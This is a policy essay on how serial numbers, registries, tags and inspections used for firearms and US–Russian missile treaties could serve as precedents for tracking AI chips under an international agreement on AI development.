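# Serial numbers, marks and tracking records as precedents for tracking AI chips under a treaty

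## What tracking chips under a treaty would require

A serial number distinguishes one item from all others of its kind. Gun makers, aircraft manufacturers, drug companies and arms inspectors have used serial numbers for decades, mostly to catch thieves, forgers and smugglers. Researchers now propose to number and track AI chips in much the same way, so that countries that agreed to limit AI development could check on one another. The main difference is that the cheater in the older schemes was usually a private person or a firm, while under a treaty it would be a state adversary, a government that wants to break the rules and can give orders to the companies, officials and laboratories on its territory.

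### From foundry to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many multiplications and additions needed to train and run an AI model. A single chip, as the industry uses the word, contains several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a logic die that does the computing, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that hold data and feed it quickly to the die, and an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring on which the die and memory sit side by side.

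Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, manufactures none of its hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan, which has roughly 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, though NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also names Samsung. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the die and memory into one package. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final product, with the package on a circuit board, the board in a server and the server in a rack. One current Nvidia design links 72 AI chips in a rack, but the company also sells smaller modules that other firms build into their own servers.

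*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces several routes from there to the data centre. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell. Others buy through a few big distributors, which mostly supply a much larger and more scattered group of resellers. So counting chips is fairly easy at the start of the path and hard at the end. Chips are also built into boards and servers along the way, and a registry that lists only servers will not show that somebody has removed a board from one and sold it.

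### Why the location of chips matters

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI system above a certain size. Neither government can watch everything the other's computers do. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that each could instead account for nearly all the AI chips in existence and then confirm that those chips are being used for something the agreement permits, which would leave a secret project very little to run on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the reasons for watching hardware in particular. Advanced AI requires it, large installations are hard to hide, few companies make it, and a government can measure it or withhold it. Data and algorithms are far easier to copy and pass on.

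Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on searches for data centres instead of tracking chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Newer training methods also let distant sites work together, so no single site need look suspiciously large. New AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Under the low-tech version of Scher and Thiergart's plan, which could start soon, countries would declare their chips, a registry would record them, and inspectors would visit the declared sites and check a random sample. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments delay, the hardware could become too hard to track and they could lose the option of restraining AI at all.

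### Counterfeits, diverted chips and undeclared ones

A mark is anything on the item itself that identifies it, such as a stamp in steel, a label, an ink or a code that the factory burns into a chip. A registry lists which numbered items exist, who holds them and where they are. A provenance record documents where an item came from and who has held it since. Authentication is a test of whether an item is the one its mark identifies. An inspector checking a server would read the mark, look up the number in the registry, follow the provenance record back to the factory and test whether the hardware is genuine.

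Three quite different problems can defeat that inspector, and people often run them together.

A counterfeit is an item that someone passes off as something it is not, whether or not it is a copy. For example, a worn chip from a scrapped server is a counterfeit if a trader cleans it, relabels it and sells it as new.

Diversion means moving a genuine item to a person or place it was not meant for. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the real servers had already gone, and non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers were left in their place for inspectors to find. The replicas were counterfeits used to hide the diversion of the real servers.

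An undeclared item is a genuine one that nobody entered in the registry. For example, a government might join a treaty, declare 100,000 chips and leave out another 10,000 in an army warehouse. Those 10,000 chips are genuine and have not been moved.

Authentication would detect the relabelled chip but not the diverted server or the hidden 10,000 chips, because both are what they appear to be. Comparing the hardware on site with the registry would detect diversion, provided an inspector visits and can tell a replica from a working machine. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a twentieth of the listed chips are missing, the chance that n chips drawn at random from the list are all present is about 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at around 60 draws. The sample size needed is nearly the same for a list of ten thousand chips as for one of ten million. But a sample of any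 size would miss the hidden chips in the warehouse, because they are not on the list.

The warehouse example is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Searching for those chips from outside works only when many are kept together. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images, but a hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside.

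*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It points out that spreading a training run over many small sites wastes computing power, so a cheat who does it needs more chips in total. A registry that covers a large fraction of the world's chips therefore becomes hard to evade without large-scale smuggling or secret manufacture. This is a fair point about new chips, but for the existing stock it depends heavily on how large the fraction is, because a registry that covered 95% of today's chips would still miss about a million of them.

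Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if inspectors can follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, they need to search for hidden chips only when a country joins, because no new chips can be added to the hidden stock afterwards. Sales records would help with that first search. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

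### Five questions for any scheme

The same five questions apply to a rifle, a jet engine part, a box of pills or an AI chip.

1. Can a cheat remove, copy or move the mark? A sticker peels off. Avellar and Grunewald warn of swapping, in which someone strips the number from one chip and fixes it to another. A secret key inside the chip is harder to shift, but anyone who managed to extract it could make a different chip answer in its place.

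2. Who writes the record? Quite often it is the party whom the record is supposed to constrain. US export officials, for example, work largely from licence applications and shipping declarations that exporters file. Those add up past shipments to a customer and do not show what is in the customer's building today.

3. Does anyone check the item where it ends up? A shipment can have perfect paperwork on arrival and be gone a week later. Checking takes a visit, and it also takes a list, because inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there. (Without a list they can still notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner bought.)

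4. Would anyone notice an item that nobody had entered? The registry itself is no help here. The answer has to come from some independent source, such as a count of what the factory produced, electricity use, satellite images or an informant. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which is part of the reason they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

5. Who has to be honest? This means listing everyone whose lie would be enough to break the scheme. For a chip the candidates include the designer, the foundry, the packager, the assembler, the seller, the owner and the inspector.

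The answer to the last question changes most when a state is cheating. A company that wants to falsify a chip's history has to fool or bribe the other companies that handled it, but a government can instruct the ones on its territory to go along. Signatures from ten firms in one country may therefore be no stronger evidence than one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips from the factory onwards is technically sufficient if it is backed by controls on transfers and on the factories themselves. But they assume that each country carries this out properly, and they leave aside how the United States and China would verify that about each other.

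### Three tiers of adversary

How strong a mark must be depends on who attacks it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property a chip either has or lacks, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors who want to save on licence costs or avoid reporting mostly attack the software. They alter the firmware (the built-in code that starts and controls the chip) or exploit mistakes in the code that checks licences. Existing techniques can counter these attacks in principle. For instance, a chip can be designed to run only firmware with the maker's digital signature.

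Well-resourced non-state actors working from a country that leaves them alone can attack the hardware as well, though only selectively. They can use commercially available equipment to measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions and work out a secret key from the pattern. They can also disturb the voltage as the chip checks its licence, to try to make the check go wrong.

State laboratories can open a chip, probe its wiring and re-cut its circuits with a focused ion beam. No known chip can withstand such an attack, so Ansari sets a different standard for states than for companies and non-state groups. Cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying. An attack by a state should leave evidence that someone can find later by inspecting the site, cutting a chip open and examining the cross-section, or noticing inconsistent registry entries. The model is the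 International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from misusing its nuclear material but try to ensure that misuse would be detected.

This looks like the right standard for chips that inspectors get to see. It doesn't help with chips hidden in a warehouse, because inspectors can't check them for tampering without finding them first. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage over chip inspectors, because nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors at a border can pick up and chips, as Ansari acknowledges, do not.

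Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. That may be right, but Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, and one billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip. Cost is therefore a much more reliable barrier to tampering with a million chips than with ten thousand.

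Ansari considers an attack on the production line the more serious threat from a state. Someone inserts a backdoor, a hidden weakness they can use later, during design, fabrication or packaging, and every chip in the production run then carries it. This costs almost nothing per chip. The standard of leaving evidence is also much less useful here, because nobody has tampered with any individual chip. An inspector who cuts one open and compares it with others from the same run will find that they match. To find the backdoor, the inspector would need an agreed design to compare against, which is why Scher and Thiergart suggest that treaty parties might have to evaluate each other's chip designs and test the finished product, as well as monitor the factories.

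About 90% of advanced fabrication takes place at one company, so inspectors have few places to count chips, but an attacker who reached the right production lines there could compromise much of the world's supply. Not every AI chip is made at TSMC or Samsung for an American designer. NVIDIA, for example, lists China's Huawei among its competitors. A government that controlled its own foundry could evade tracking without a backdoor by ordering extra wafers and leaving the chips off the registry.

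## Serial numbers on guns, 1968 to 2026

The Gun Control Act of 1968 made serial numbers compulsory on guns in the United States. Licensed manufacturers and importers must put a number on every gun's frame or receiver, the central part that houses the firing mechanism, and may not use the same number twice. Licensed dealers must record each gun they receive and each person they transfer one to. Congress wanted the police to be able to trace guns used in crimes without burdening law-abiding owners, so the records cover dealers' transactions and very little of what owners do with their guns.

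### The depth of the stamp

For more than thirty years the regulations required only that the number be legible, conspicuous and hard to remove. Some manufacturers stamped very lightly or used tiny characters, and police often sent in numbers they had misread. In 1999 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the agency that enforces the Act, proposed that numbers be at least 0.005 inches deep and 3/32 of an inch high.

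ATF's *Identification Markings Placed on Firearms*, the final rule of 2001, reports that eleven of the fourteen comments on marking depth opposed the proposal. Thompson/Center Arms, which made about 20,000 receivers a year, put the cost at $100,000 initially and $50,000 a year after that. The manufacturers' association warned that pressing harder could deform the barrel and receiver. ATF relented, and since January 2002 serial numbers have had to be at least 0.003 inches (about 0.08 mm) deep and 1/16 of an inch high, which most manufacturers could manage with the machines they had.

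Thompson/Center's running cost comes to $2.50 a gun. An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a chip maker with the same complaint would deserve much less sympathy.

ATF also conceded that anyone who makes a deliberate effort can remove any marking. It wanted numbers that would survive ordinary wear and refinishing. Since a cheat has always been able to remove a gun's serial number, it is more useful to ask whether someone else can recover the number afterward.

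### Restoring a number

Examiners can often recover a serial number that has been removed from a gun, because stamping permanently deforms the metal around each character and below the visible mark. Some of that deformed metal may remain after the number is gone, and it generally dissolves faster in acid than the metal around it. An examiner can therefore polish the surface and swab it with an etching solution to make the characters reappear as shallow grooves, then read them under slanting light. OSAC (2023), a US body that writes forensic standards, notes that the method fails if none of the deformed metal is left.

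White and Keller (2015), in *Restoration of firearm serial numbers with electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD)*, completely polished away numbers stamped in steel and examined the metal with an electron microscope. They could still see evidence of deformation from the stamp about 0.76 mm below the surface, ten times the legal minimum depth of the number.

In *Misidentifications of Alphanumeric Characters in Serial Number Restorations*, Waszczuk, Peacock and colleagues stamped six random characters into each of 64 steel plates, removed them, and then etched the plates to restore the characters. The person doing the etching recovered all six characters on 57 plates, or 89%. Other people, some trained and some not, then tried to read the results and did noticeably worse on certain letters. Adjusted for how often each character appeared, their error rate was 62% for G and about 50% for Q and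 S. Most of the misread Qs were read as zeros.

Waszczuk and colleagues also reviewed sixteen proficiency tests taken by forensic examiners since 2014. Every participant got the whole number right in one test, but in another, participants identified 72% of the characters correctly on average, and only about 60% recognised an N. The researchers think the depth of the stamping or removal probably explains the difference. A misread character is arguably worse than a missing one because it may lead police to the wrong gun. A check digit, an extra character calculated from the others, would reveal most of these errors, and a new numbering scheme for chips could include one.

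Results from real cases are much poorer. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), police requested traces on 204,387 guns with obliterated numbers between 2000 and 2021, and ATF traced 56,603 of them, or 28%. The yearly rate fell from 34% to 23% over the period. These rates are not directly comparable with the laboratory's 89%, because a successful trace needs a paper trail as well as a readable number. Even 28% may overstate the success rate for all guns with obliterated numbers, because police presumably did not request traces on many that they considered untraceable. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University told ATF that an estimated 9% to 20% of crime guns nationwide had their numbers removed, while only about 3% of the trace requests in 2000 concerned such guns.

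Whether examiners can restore an erased number also depends on how the manufacturer made the mark. UNLIREC, the UN's disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, explains that examiners do best with marks made by applying pressure to the metal, so UN guidelines recommend a stamp at least 0.2 mm deep, more than twice the US minimum. Laser engraving has still attracted a lot of interest because it is faster, more precise and cheaper per gun. When American police chiefs complained to ATF that laser-etched numbers were easier to obliterate, ATF replied that the Act allows engraving and that only Congress could change that. A paper label on a server is worse than either kind of mark, because peeling it off leaves no deformed metal from which to restore the number.

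### One trace, from the police to the first buyer

Suppose police in Ohio find a pistol at the scene of a shooting. A detective records the manufacturer, model, calibre and serial number and sends them to ATF's National Tracing Center, most likely through the eTrace website. Staff at the centre check that the description fits a gun that exists. Police initially misidentify about 30% of guns, and the centre can resolve most of the discrepancies at this point. Staff then search the few records that ATF itself holds for anything that might shorten the trace. These include dealers' reports of stolen guns and of customers who bought two or more handguns within five business days.

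If that turns up nothing, the centre contacts the manufacturer, which checks its books and names the wholesaler that received the pistol. The wholesaler names the dealer. The dealer finds the Form 4473 that the buyer filled in and gives the centre the buyer's name, which the centre passes to the detective. Each company has 24 hours to reply. If one has closed, ATF should already have its books, because a dealer that goes out of business must send them in within 30 days. ATF received 65 million pages of these records in 2021 and had a backlog of 47 million. Even so, the centre used these records to answer just over half of all police requests between 2000 and 2021.

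A trace usually ends with the first buyer, whose name is on the form, because federal law does not require private owners to keep a record when they sell a gun. The first buyer may have parted with the pistol ten years ago. ATF can trace it further only if somebody later sold it back to a dealer.

Sometimes police need only the name of a gun's first buyer. After a gunman attacked an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, a trace of the gun he left behind identified him, and police arrested him within hours (ATF 2026). In a Georgia case, traces led to straw purchasers, people who buy guns for somebody else. Investigators traced about 116 guns as they worked their way up to the organisation that was smuggling them into Mexico.

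Congress deliberately made the process roundabout. A 1986 law restricts ATF from collecting dealers' records, and since 2012 Congress has permanently barred it from spending money to centralise them. ATF's *Fact Sheet* stresses that eTrace is not a registry. As a partial substitute, many large manufacturers and wholesalers let the tracing centre search their sales records by serial number, but keep the data themselves. The centre used this service more than 310,000 times in 2021. Chip makers reluctant to hand over their customer lists might accept something similar. An inspector could use it to find out who bought a particular chip, but not to get the full list that inspections need.

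ATF handled nearly 655,000 trace requests in fiscal year 2025. It counted 84% of the requests from 2021 as completed, but this overstates the success rate because a trace counts as complete once ATF has confirmed the manufacturer or importer. ATF more recently estimated that roughly 75% of requests give police a usable lead. The most common reason for failure in 2021 was an invalid or incomplete description of the gun, which affected 8.5% of all requests. Another 3.7% were duplicates.

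A further 3.2% of requests concerned guns made before the Act, which need no serial number unless somebody has remanufactured them. That share has fallen from 11.6% in 2000, but requests still involve these guns more than half a century after the law. AI chips go out of date much faster than guns, so unregistered old chips should matter less with each year of a treaty, although they could matter a great deal in the first few.

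Dealers write these records about themselves, but the police can rely on them partly because each transfer between companies leaves two entries, one with the seller and one with the recipient. A dealer who sold the pistol off the books would have trouble denying that it ever arrived, because the wholesaler's entry would show the shipment. Dealers also have good reason to cooperate. One who ignores trace requests must send ATF three years of records and then keep sending records every month, a requirement ATF has not had to impose since 2002. Neither safeguard would work as well against a government, which could tell the wholesaler and the dealer to record the same false information.

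The other weakness is that a trace starts only after police have recovered a gun, and then works out where it came from. ATF does not visit first buyers to see whether they still own the guns they bought. A chip inspector would have to check that buyers still have their chips.

### Tracing between countries

Investigators tracing a gun across borders follow the same chain, but with governments as intermediaries. According to the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, they usually approach the country that made or last imported the weapon, then follow the records forward to the last legal holder. In some cases they can contact the companies directly. Police in 52 foreign countries can send requests about American guns through eTrace, and Interpol runs a database called iARMS that police forces use to report missing guns and ask one another for traces.

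Two international agreements set out what governments should do. The UN Firearms Protocol of 2001 is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, which do not include the United States. The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 covers all UN members, but it is a political commitment with no legal force.

The marking duties in the two are similar. A manufacturer must give each gun a unique mark. An importing country must ensure that the gun also carries that country's name and, where possible, the year of import, and must add a unique mark if the gun arrives without one. With an import mark, investigators know which government to ask first and don't have to search through decades of earlier owners. The Instrument also directs states to put the main mark on a structural part such as the frame or receiver, and to either mark and securely store any illicit guns they find or destroy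 them. Each state decides how to make the mark.

The duty to answer tracing requests is weaker. Parties to the Protocol must cooperate in tracing and respond promptly, within their available means, but the Protocol does not apply to transactions between states. Under the Instrument, a government may delay its answer, withhold information or refuse to answer, on grounds that include national security. Neither agreement provides for inspectors. A defence ministry that ignores a foreign tracing request risks little more than embarrassment, while an American dealer who refuses to answer ATF can quickly face penalties.

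These terms suited the negotiators' main concern, which was criminals and traffickers. The Small Arms Survey (2009) observed that tracing remained mainly a police tool and that its use in war zones was poorly understood. At the latest review conference, in 2024, states resolved to use new technology for marking guns, keeping records and recovering obliterated marks. That could improve the evidence, but a government with something to hide could still refuse a tracing request.

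### Weapons that governments passed on

Much of the field evidence comes from Conflict Armament Research, an independent organisation founded in 2011. Its investigators work mainly in Africa and the Middle East. According to the World Customs Organization, they examine weapons in person and try to track them from source to use. The European Union and several European governments have paid for the work.

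Investigators often find that the marks on guns have been removed. Obliterated marks were one pattern among weapons seized in Bahrain between 2013 and 2018, and those weapons were also linked to cargoes that patrols had intercepted in the Arabian Sea and the Gulf of Aden. *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood, 2023) examined records of 126 guns, mostly Kalashnikov types, documented over ten years in a single state. Local actors had removed the marks from those guns.

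Inkstick's *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* describes two models of assault rifle, an Iraqi one from 1987 and a Chinese one from 2011, that investigators repeatedly found with their marks obliterated. Over seven years, they found both models in this condition in several West African countries and in Syria. It seems more likely that a supplier erased the marks before the rifles spread than that armed groups thousands of kilometres apart all erased them from the same two models. But that is an inference, and it doesn't identify the supplier.

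Investigators can still recognise a gun's model after its serial number has been removed. Conflict Armament Research publishes a guide to identifying North Korean weapons by their design, which also covers crates with false descriptions of their contents. However, removing the number hides which individual rifle it is, and therefore who bought it. Similarly, an expert could identify the model of an unlabelled AI chip but would not know which data centre it belonged in.

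Marks added later can fill part of the gap. After Islamic State fighters attacked prisons in north-east Syria in 2021 and 2022, investigators found nine weapons with an extra mark unrelated to their factory serial numbers. They had not seen the mark on any of the more than 1,000 other weapons they had documented in the area since 2020. Conflict Armament Research's *Distinctive markings on weapons used in Syria prison breaks* concludes that someone who had held all nine weapons applied the mark, and that the weapons had very probably once belonged to Turkish-backed Syrian forces. Chip inspectors could likewise fix their own tags to the hardware on a first visit, which would give them a record that did not depend on the manufacturer or the owner.

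In these investigations, governments both lost weapons to diversion and diverted weapons themselves. At least a fifth of the weapons seized in connection with jihadist groups in the central Sahel had come from the custody of eight North and West African states. In South Sudan's civil war, neighbouring states acted as intermediaries in supplying military equipment to the warring parties.

The United States, too, apparently gave Syrian opposition fighters weapons that it had bought from Eastern European countries under agreements not to re-export them. Islamic State captured some of them and used them in Iraq against America's own partners. The Defense Post's *Did ISIS kill Iraqis with weapons the US gave to Syrian fighters?* reports these findings by Conflict Armament Research. Physical evidence revealed the transfer only after the weapons had reached the battlefield.

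A promise not to re-export is about the weakest control on transfers. The seller has a document from the buyer's government but cannot check what happens next. Conflict Armament Research analysed a sample of these end-user documents in 2019 and called export certification practices "deeply inconsistent". Civilian parts are at least as hard to control. For example, an EU company made electromagnetic brakes with a stated use in medical vehicles, and investigators found them being used to steer Turkish missiles in Syria.

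### Guns that never had a number

The Act requires licensed manufacturers and importers to put serial numbers on guns, but federal law generally does not require this of a private person who makes an ordinary gun for personal use. Machine guns are an exception, and anyone who makes one must number it. A home-made gun without a number is thus an undeclared item. How well it works depends on its maker's skill, no dealer has recorded it, and the authorities are likely to learn of it only when the police recover it.

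A gap in the definitions made the problem worse. The Act treats the frame or receiver as the firearm and requires the serial number there, but neither it nor the National Firearms Act of 1934 defines either term (Federal Register, 2022). Companies sold nearly finished frames for buyers to complete at home, arguing that these were not yet frames and so needed no number or entry in a dealer's books. ATF's 2022 rule widened the definition to cover many of these parts and kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025.

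A chip treaty would also need to settle early which part carries the serial number. If only the finished package is numbered, a bare logic die would not count as a chip, and a country with its own packaging plant could finish unregistered dies. Numbering dies at the foundry would close that gap, but a government that controls a foundry could still have it make unnumbered dies.

Armed groups have also made unnumbered weapons in quantity. In 2017, Islamic State was using four models of improvised launcher. Because the group's finished weapons had no serial numbers, Conflict Armament Research spent 18 months tracing the goods used to make them. It found front companies, false names and people buying on the group's behalf. More recently, its investigators documented over 800 missile and drone components from shipments seized in the Red Sea on their way to the Houthis in Yemen, and found evidence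 of continuing supply from Iran.

This approach may work better for AI chips than it does for guns. Logic dies made on a secret production line would still need high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia gets from only three companies. If one of those companies shipped far more memory than the registered chips could use, inspectors would have reason to suspect undeclared chips. The check would be much less effective against a country that also made its own memory.

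## Numbered missiles in US–Russian arms control, 1988 to 2026

Governments that trace guns mostly expect cheating by thieves or traffickers, whereas American and Soviet arms negotiators expected any cheating to come from the other government. Because that government owned the weapons, ran the factories and wrote the records, neither side would rely on the other's paperwork alone, and each agreed to let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases.

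The INF Treaty, which took effect in 1988, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and destroyed them. After that, any missile of a banned type was a violation, whatever its serial number. START I, which the two sides signed in 1991, was harder to check because each side could keep long-range missiles up to a limit, so an inspector could not tell that a missile was illegal by recognising its type. A treaty that limited AI chips without banning them would be hard to check for the same reason.

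The START I negotiators chose to count mostly launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, and credited each type of missile with a set number of warheads. Silos stay in place, so they can be counted by satellite. But some missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so the negotiators required each of those missiles to have a serial number. The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines this unique identifier as a production number that the owner applies and never repeats. The treaty's *Notification Protocol* gave each side five days to report a change in its declared forces, and reports on mobile missiles had to include the identifier and the location.

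### A number on every missile and bomber

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them (counting one per bomber), and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Every long-range bomber and missile, including missiles in silos and on submarines, now needed a unique identifier.

Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applies the number with its own technology and chooses its size, but may never change the number. The owner repeats it on the canister if the missile is in one. If the missile is deployed, the owner also repeats it on or near the launcher, so that nobody has to lift a missile out of a silo to read it. For bombers, the United States planned to use their existing tail numbers, according to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis.

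Repeating a missile's number on its canister is convenient, but the number on the canister is only the owner's claim about what is inside. Replica servers were used to exploit the same weakness in the Super Micro case.

Each side updated the shared database every six months and notified the other of changes in between. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that they had exchanged 19,852 notifications by early 2020, or more than 2,000 a year. The state under inspection chose the number, applied the mark and wrote the record, and the other side's safeguard was its right to inspect.

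### One inspection, step by step

Suppose American inspectors want to check a Russian missile base. Russia has already declared how many warheads are on the deployed missiles there, and the database lists its missiles by number and location. The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice of the team's arrival, but does not say which site it will inspect. The team leader names the site and the type of inspection in a written note only after landing, normally within four hours. Russia must then restrict movement at the site, which leaves it little time to drive an extra missile away.

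At the base, the Russian escorts declare how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, are on each deployed missile. The inspectors choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles. They also read the identifiers of that missile and of every non-deployed missile that was on the site when the restrictions began. The escorts decide where the inspectors stand, but each identifier must be legible from there.

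The inspectors then compare the numbers they have read with the database. Russia would have to explain a number that was not in the database, or one that belonged at another base. If the two sides disagree about how the visit went, each can put its version in the inspection report.

Each side could make ten inspections a year at operational bases and eight at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Both used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2020 they had carried out 328 inspections between them, close to the maximum.

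A host could still have painted the same number on two missiles and kept them at different bases. Inspectors would have caught this only by seeing both missiles, and the treaty allowed only one inspection in a country at a time. But a team could go straight from one site to another, and it did not have to name the second site until it was finishing at the first. A host that kept duplicates therefore took a real risk, though not an enormous one, because there were only 18 visits a year.

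In one case the inspectors applied their own marks. The United States stored old bombers in Arizona, sealed against dust and heat. Russian inspectors could look inside the weapons bays of one bomber of each type and then put unique tamper-proof seals on those bays. On later visits they only had to confirm that the seals were intact. Chip inspectors could similarly count the chips in a rack once and then seal it, although technicians would break the seal whenever they replaced a faulty part.

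### Tags for a missile the other side owns

American officials had originally hoped to give every legal missile a tag that nobody could copy or move, rather than just a painted number. Inspectors could then be sure that a missile was one the treaty allowed. In 1989 the US government demonstrated its leading design, the reflective particle tag, to the Soviet delegation. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) describes how a contractor, BDM, then tested it and several competing designs for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency.

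The reflective particle tag is a patch of acrylic plastic with flakes of a shiny iron mineral scattered through it. An inspector daubs the mixture onto the missile and lets it harden, which fixes the flakes at random positions and angles. A reading device lights the patch from 20 directions in turn and records the reflections each time. On a later visit, the inspector repeats the readings, and a computer calculates how closely they match the originals.

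To copy the tag, a forger would have to set thousands of microscopic flakes at the right angles. A photograph would not work, because its reflections would not change correctly as the light moved. To transfer the tag, someone would have to prise hardened plastic off the missile without disturbing the flakes, and the tag reader has a video microscope for spotting damage. Tolk writes in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* that the designers at Sandia National Laboratories wanted the tag to stay secure even after a very determined adversary had held it for years.

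BDM put the tag through functional, environmental and operational tests, which mostly show whether a tag works in the field, not whether a rival's weapons laboratory could forge it. Sandia's revised version did better than the original in a second round of tests in April 1992 and was easier to apply. The agency archived ten working prototype systems. More recently, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, also at Sandia, described the current generation as a robust, cheap, high-security tag. They were judging their own laboratory's product, but the basic idea looks sound.

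Other designs used the missile itself as the tag. Some missile casings are made of fibreglass or a similar composite, with a random internal structure that an ultrasonic scanner can map from its echoes. With no patch to transfer, a forger would have to reproduce the inside of the casing. In tests on samples, the system was very unlikely to mistake one piece of material for another. But it too often failed to recognise the same spot on the same sample, because the reading changed when the scanner was slightly out of position. This is a serious fault in a treaty system because a false mismatch looks like evidence that an honest country has cheated. It was also unclear whether the pattern would stay stable for years. The laboratory that developed the system recommended shelving it.

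Los Alamos tried vibrating the whole object and recording its resonant frequencies. BDM took readings from complete Minuteman missiles and thought the method promising but not yet repeatable enough. Another system magnified the surface texture of a printed label, so that a forger who copied the number would still get the texture wrong. An inspector had to judge whether two images matched, and BDM recommended replacing that judgement with an objective test.

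Another tag was made of diodes that returned a characteristic radio signal. If the diodes were mounted on a hard ceramic backing, someone might move the tag to another missile undetected. When BDM glued them directly to the missile component instead, the signal got worse. In both versions, the signal changed with temperature. Lawrence Livermore had also designed a chip that combined an identity, encryption and a sensor for tiny movements, but had not put it into production when BDM reviewed it.

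The treaties used plain numbers anyway. START I probably did so partly because none of the tags was ready for production in 1989, and BDM was still testing the improved reflective tag nine months after the presidents signed the treaty. By the time of New START, the technology had matured, but the two governments had agreed to make verification simpler and cheaper than before, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) records. *New START ABA* adds that they wanted each side to have as much freedom as possible in how it marked its own weapons.

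Countries also dislike letting a rival attach tags to their nuclear weapons. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues warn that standard tags may be unacceptable on warheads because the host country would worry about safety and intrusion. They revisit a Sandia idea from the early 1990s that separates the tag from the weapon. The host would keep one tag for each warhead and show at a short-notice inspection that it had no more warheads than tags. Data-centre owners may well object to strangers handling their hardware too, and separate tags would at least let inspectors check a total without touching any chips.

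### Satellites and factory gates

The simple numbers were good enough largely because the United States and Russia had other sources of information. Both countries got most of the information they needed from their own satellites and other national means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Data exchanges and inspections mainly confirmed that information.

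An undeclared missile would not appear in the database, so finding one depended on these outside sources or on watching production. Under START I, American monitors worked continuously at Votkinsk, the plant that made Russia's mobile missiles. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes monitoring a factory's gate and perimeter in this way to verify how many missiles leave. Monitors can ignore anything too small to hold a missile, so they need to learn little about the factory's other work.

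The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, and Russia refused to restore it under New START. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* judged that this notice, together with identifiers, data exchanges and inspections, would reveal any militarily significant breach. But Russia was unlikely to give notice of a missile it meant to hide, so the satellites would have had to detect that missile without advance warning.

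The case for monitors inside the factory would be stronger for AI chips than for missiles, because a chip fits in a hand and inspectors watching the gate for large vehicles would miss it. They would need to count wafers and finished packages on the production line, where companies keep some of their most valuable secrets.

### Suspension and expiry

The two sides agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 but never resumed inspections. On 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended its participation (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). It stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. The United States withheld its own data in response, and in June it also stopped sending most notifications and facilitating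 Russian inspections, though it kept notifying Russia of missile launches under an older agreement (State Department, 2023).

This left the United States trying to verify the limits with satellites and other intelligence alone. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and it could not tell whether this had happened. Satellites and other intelligence could not replace the declarations of how many warheads each missile carried, or the inspectors who looked under the nose cone. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

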